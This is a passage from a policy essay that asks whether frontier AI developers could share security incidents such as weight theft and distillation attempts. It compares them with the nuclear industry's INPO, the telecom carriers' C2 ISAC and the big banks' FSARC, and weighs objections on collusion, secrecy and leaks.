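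INPO also collects reports of unusual events, and its staff decide which ones matter. The NRC noted in 1982 that American plants produced several thousand of these a year, too many for one utility to screen cheaply. *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), explains that WANO's most important reports contain recommendations that members are expected to carry out. Visiting teams from other operators later check whether the recommendations worked. In a similar arrangement among developers, B could find out whether A had replaced its cloud keys after the warning.

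Insurance adds financial pressure to the peer pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, writes essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). The Oil Spill Commission found that NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office and that sites with better grades paid lower premiums. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and could lose its insurance.

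INPO's criticism can also lead to executives losing their jobs. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The owner submitted a recovery plan, but a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it. Several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

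### Did INPO make operators report more?

The most direct evidence comes from a database of equipment failures. According to the NRC, plants had contributed to it voluntarily since 1974, but too few utilities took part for the data to be much use. The NRC was drafting a rule to make such reports compulsory when INPO announced in July 1981 that it would take over the database. NRC staff then proposed dropping failure reports from the rule. INPO's inspectors would check each utility's participation during their visits, and the NRC expected this to produce significantly more and better reports.

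It is less clear how far utilities met those expectations. In a later review, NRC staff doubted that their existing checks would bring "further improvements" in the quality and timeliness of reports. The phrase implies that reporting had already improved, though not by how much, and the staff still planned site visits to look for gaps. Utilities also knew that the NRC could revive its rule if they fell short. INPO's peer pressure and the threat of regulation came at the same time, so nobody can tell which one led reluctant plant managers to file reports.

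There is more evidence on how the plants performed. According to Claims Journal, American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. Emergency shutdowns also became rarer. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth study of the change, treats the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns. But operators also gained decades of experience over this period, under a stricter regulator. The Oil Spill Commission concludes only that INPO "does appear to have helped". None of these measures shows directly whether operators became more candid.

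INPO's members also have unusually good reasons to be open with one another, since they compete little. A utility mostly sells electricity in its own region, and few customers choose a supplier by its reactors' record, so a bad grade embarrasses executives but hardly reduces sales. By contrast, developer B's customers could move to developer A within weeks.

But an accident at one plant can harm every operator. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States, according to Camacho, and led Germany to phase it out. Utilities learned this from Three Mile Island. Before that accident, according to Rees, each behaved like an "island unto itself". Frontier developers may be learning something similar from the lawsuits that followed the Hugging Face breach.

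The oil industry is a closer comparison for developers. Its companies compete, and they use a variety of technologies that they prefer to keep secret. A senior regulator warned the Oil Spill Commission that companies might resist inspections that could reveal confidential designs to rivals. The commission still recommended a safety institute, provided that no lobbying group ran it. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, according to Meserole, but its revenue is only $3 million, while INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010. Developers also appear to have no insurer with power over them like NEIL's, and the largest could pay for most losses themselves.

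### Carriers and banks

Two groups of large competitors have chosen small circles of their own, although both already belonged to wider ones:

| | C2 ISAC | Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 May 2026 | 24 October 2016 |
| Founding members | AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon, Zayo | Bank of America, BNY Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street, Wells Fargo |
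| Control | A board of the members' chief information security officers | Its members, who fund it and set their own entry criteria |
| Government | Not present in discussions, but due to receive selected findings | A partner in the work |
| Promised at launch | Real-time sharing, more members, published industry practices | Better analysis of risks to the whole financial system |

The carriers' group, the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is the closer parallel to the Forum, because its members compete for the same subscribers. These carriers had shared information since 1984 through a centre inside the federal government. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer and a member of the new board, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies had been "too restrictive" there, holding back activity that seemed minor but turned out to be part of larger attacks.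 He expects them to be "a little more raw and early" without officials present.

That is one founder's prediction. AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) names the members and the board but gives no rules on anonymity, contributions or misuse. It gives June as the centre's expected start. Closer links with suppliers were also still only planned when the board's chairman spoke to IT Brew for *Telecom giants band together to form new ISAC*.

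Clancy's examples of successful sharing come from the older channels. T-Mobile found signs of SIM boxes, devices that criminals use to send floods of spam calls and messages, and told the other carriers, which then found and blocked such boxes on their own networks. T-Mobile had no reason to hide this, since spammers abuse every network. An intrusion is more embarrassing, but the Salt Typhoon hackers got into nine telecommunications providers, so admitting to an intrusion of this kind is easier for a carrier than it would be for B if only B had been broken into.

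The banks had a different problem, which was how a small group could help those outside it. According to CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center*, the government had told all eight founders that a cyberattack on them could cause catastrophic regional or national damage. They wanted to share more among themselves, but FS-ISAC, which set up the centre, planned to distribute the centre's work to its whole membership. A small bank could then receive a warning without learning which large bank had been attacked, because the names would stay within the small group, as they did with INPO.

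FS-ISAC (2016) announced that the centre's mission was to identify and reduce systemic risk, which is broader than swapping reports of break-ins. American Banker's *FS-ISAC Establishes Big Bank Group to Tackle Systemic Risk* adds that the group would coordinate with regulators. The banks, unlike the carriers, evidently didn't think officials would spoil the discussion. We can't tell from these launch accounts who was right, because they describe intentions and contain no figures on what members later shared.

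### Why distillation was easier to talk about

The clearest case of frontier developers sharing information when everyone knows who was attacked involves distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. The article relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

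The victims had little left to hide, because all three had made public statements in February 2026. Meserole cites OpenAI's letter to a congressional committee and a Google threat report, both from the 12th, and an Anthropic post from the 23rd. OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google would have learned nothing embarrassing about Anthropic from a private message that somebody had tried to copy Claude.

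Distillation also does not reflect badly on the victim, because the copier uses the model through the same service as paying customers and does not have to break into the company's network. Being copied may even reflect well on the developer, since copiers choose good models. The three companies also share an adversary and a commercial interest in stopping it. Hindustan Times reports that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, though that estimate comes from one anonymous source.

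In the repeated game, a member loses almost nothing by warning the others about distillation, so members hardly need the threat of expulsion to keep sharing. Even so, the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The case shows that rivals can work together under their own names when their reputations are not at stake, but it provides little evidence of what they would do otherwise.

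A theft of weights would differ in most of these respects. By reporting it, B would be admitting that its defences had failed, probably before anyone else knew. The other five might not have encountered the intruder. If B suspected an employee who had since joined A, it could hardly discuss the case freely with A's head of security. Investigators might also ask B to say nothing while they worked.

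A foreign company that obtained B's weights could undercut every American developer, just as a company that distils their models can. That similarity could still help the group share. If the thief was a government, it would probably try the other five next, so B's warning would be worth more to them than an ordinary one, though B would still bear most of the harm from sharing it.

### Objections to closed groups

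A small group leaves out companies that need its warnings. Some frontier developers don't belong to the Forum, and an attacker who finds its members alert can target the others instead. Clancy concedes that C2 ISAC "won't be fully effective" until it admits more carriers. But reciprocity also depends on exclusion. If xAI received every warning without joining, any member could leave and lose nothing. The banks' plan is a reasonable compromise because outsiders receive the address and advice on what to fix, while members also learn whom the intruder attacked and can ask questions.

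Newcomers don't always want to join. Nine companies were in a US government pilot programme for advanced reactors in April 2026, and Camacho found only one of them in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. New companies have less to lose from an industry's bad reputation and may not see how membership would help them. New AI developers could reason the same way.

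Collusion is harder to rule out, because price-fixing, like candour, needs a few companies that deal with one another for years, notice when one of them cheats and can punish it. Executives who meet every month to discuss intrusions could easily move on to prices or release dates, whatever protection antitrust law gives their discussion of intrusions. Security engineers are therefore safer delegates than chief executives, although INPO's experience suggests that it is the presence of chief executives that makes others take a problem seriously. A lawyer in the room and a fixed agenda would help, but would make the participants somewhat less frank.

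The members might also tacitly agree to keep bad news from the public. Each would know about the intrusions the others had suffered and would have a reason not to be the first to go public. INPO has long faced this criticism. In 1985 a review commissioned by the industry recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants, and the utilities refused. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, fought INPO in court for nine years over access to its reports and lost in 1993. INPO argued that its experts and plant staff speak freely only in private. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit, has called some of INPO's inspections too lenient and asked whether an organisation can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it.

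INPO has one safeguard that developers could copy. It meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. Six developers could likewise agree to report any confirmed theft of weights to a named government agency within a few days, even where no law requires it. The public would still not hear about the theft, but the companies would no longer be the only ones deciding to keep it secret. Some victims would respond by telling the group less, as the carriers did when their centre was inside the government.

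Finally, a leak does more damage when the warning carries a name. A signed report identifies B to any journalist who obtains it, while an unnamed one leaves the journalist to work out whom it concerns. Under the earlier leak figures, letting 100 people read a signed warning would add $4.3 million to its expected cost, which is more than the total cost of such a warning in the repeated game.

The leak would also hurt the group. B would have five suspects and might stop sharing with all of them. Another member that feared the same treatment could then stop too, and the figures in the table suggest that would be enough to end the exchange. B could try to trace a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different wording and seeing which version appeared in print, but that would not catch an executive who phoned a reporter.
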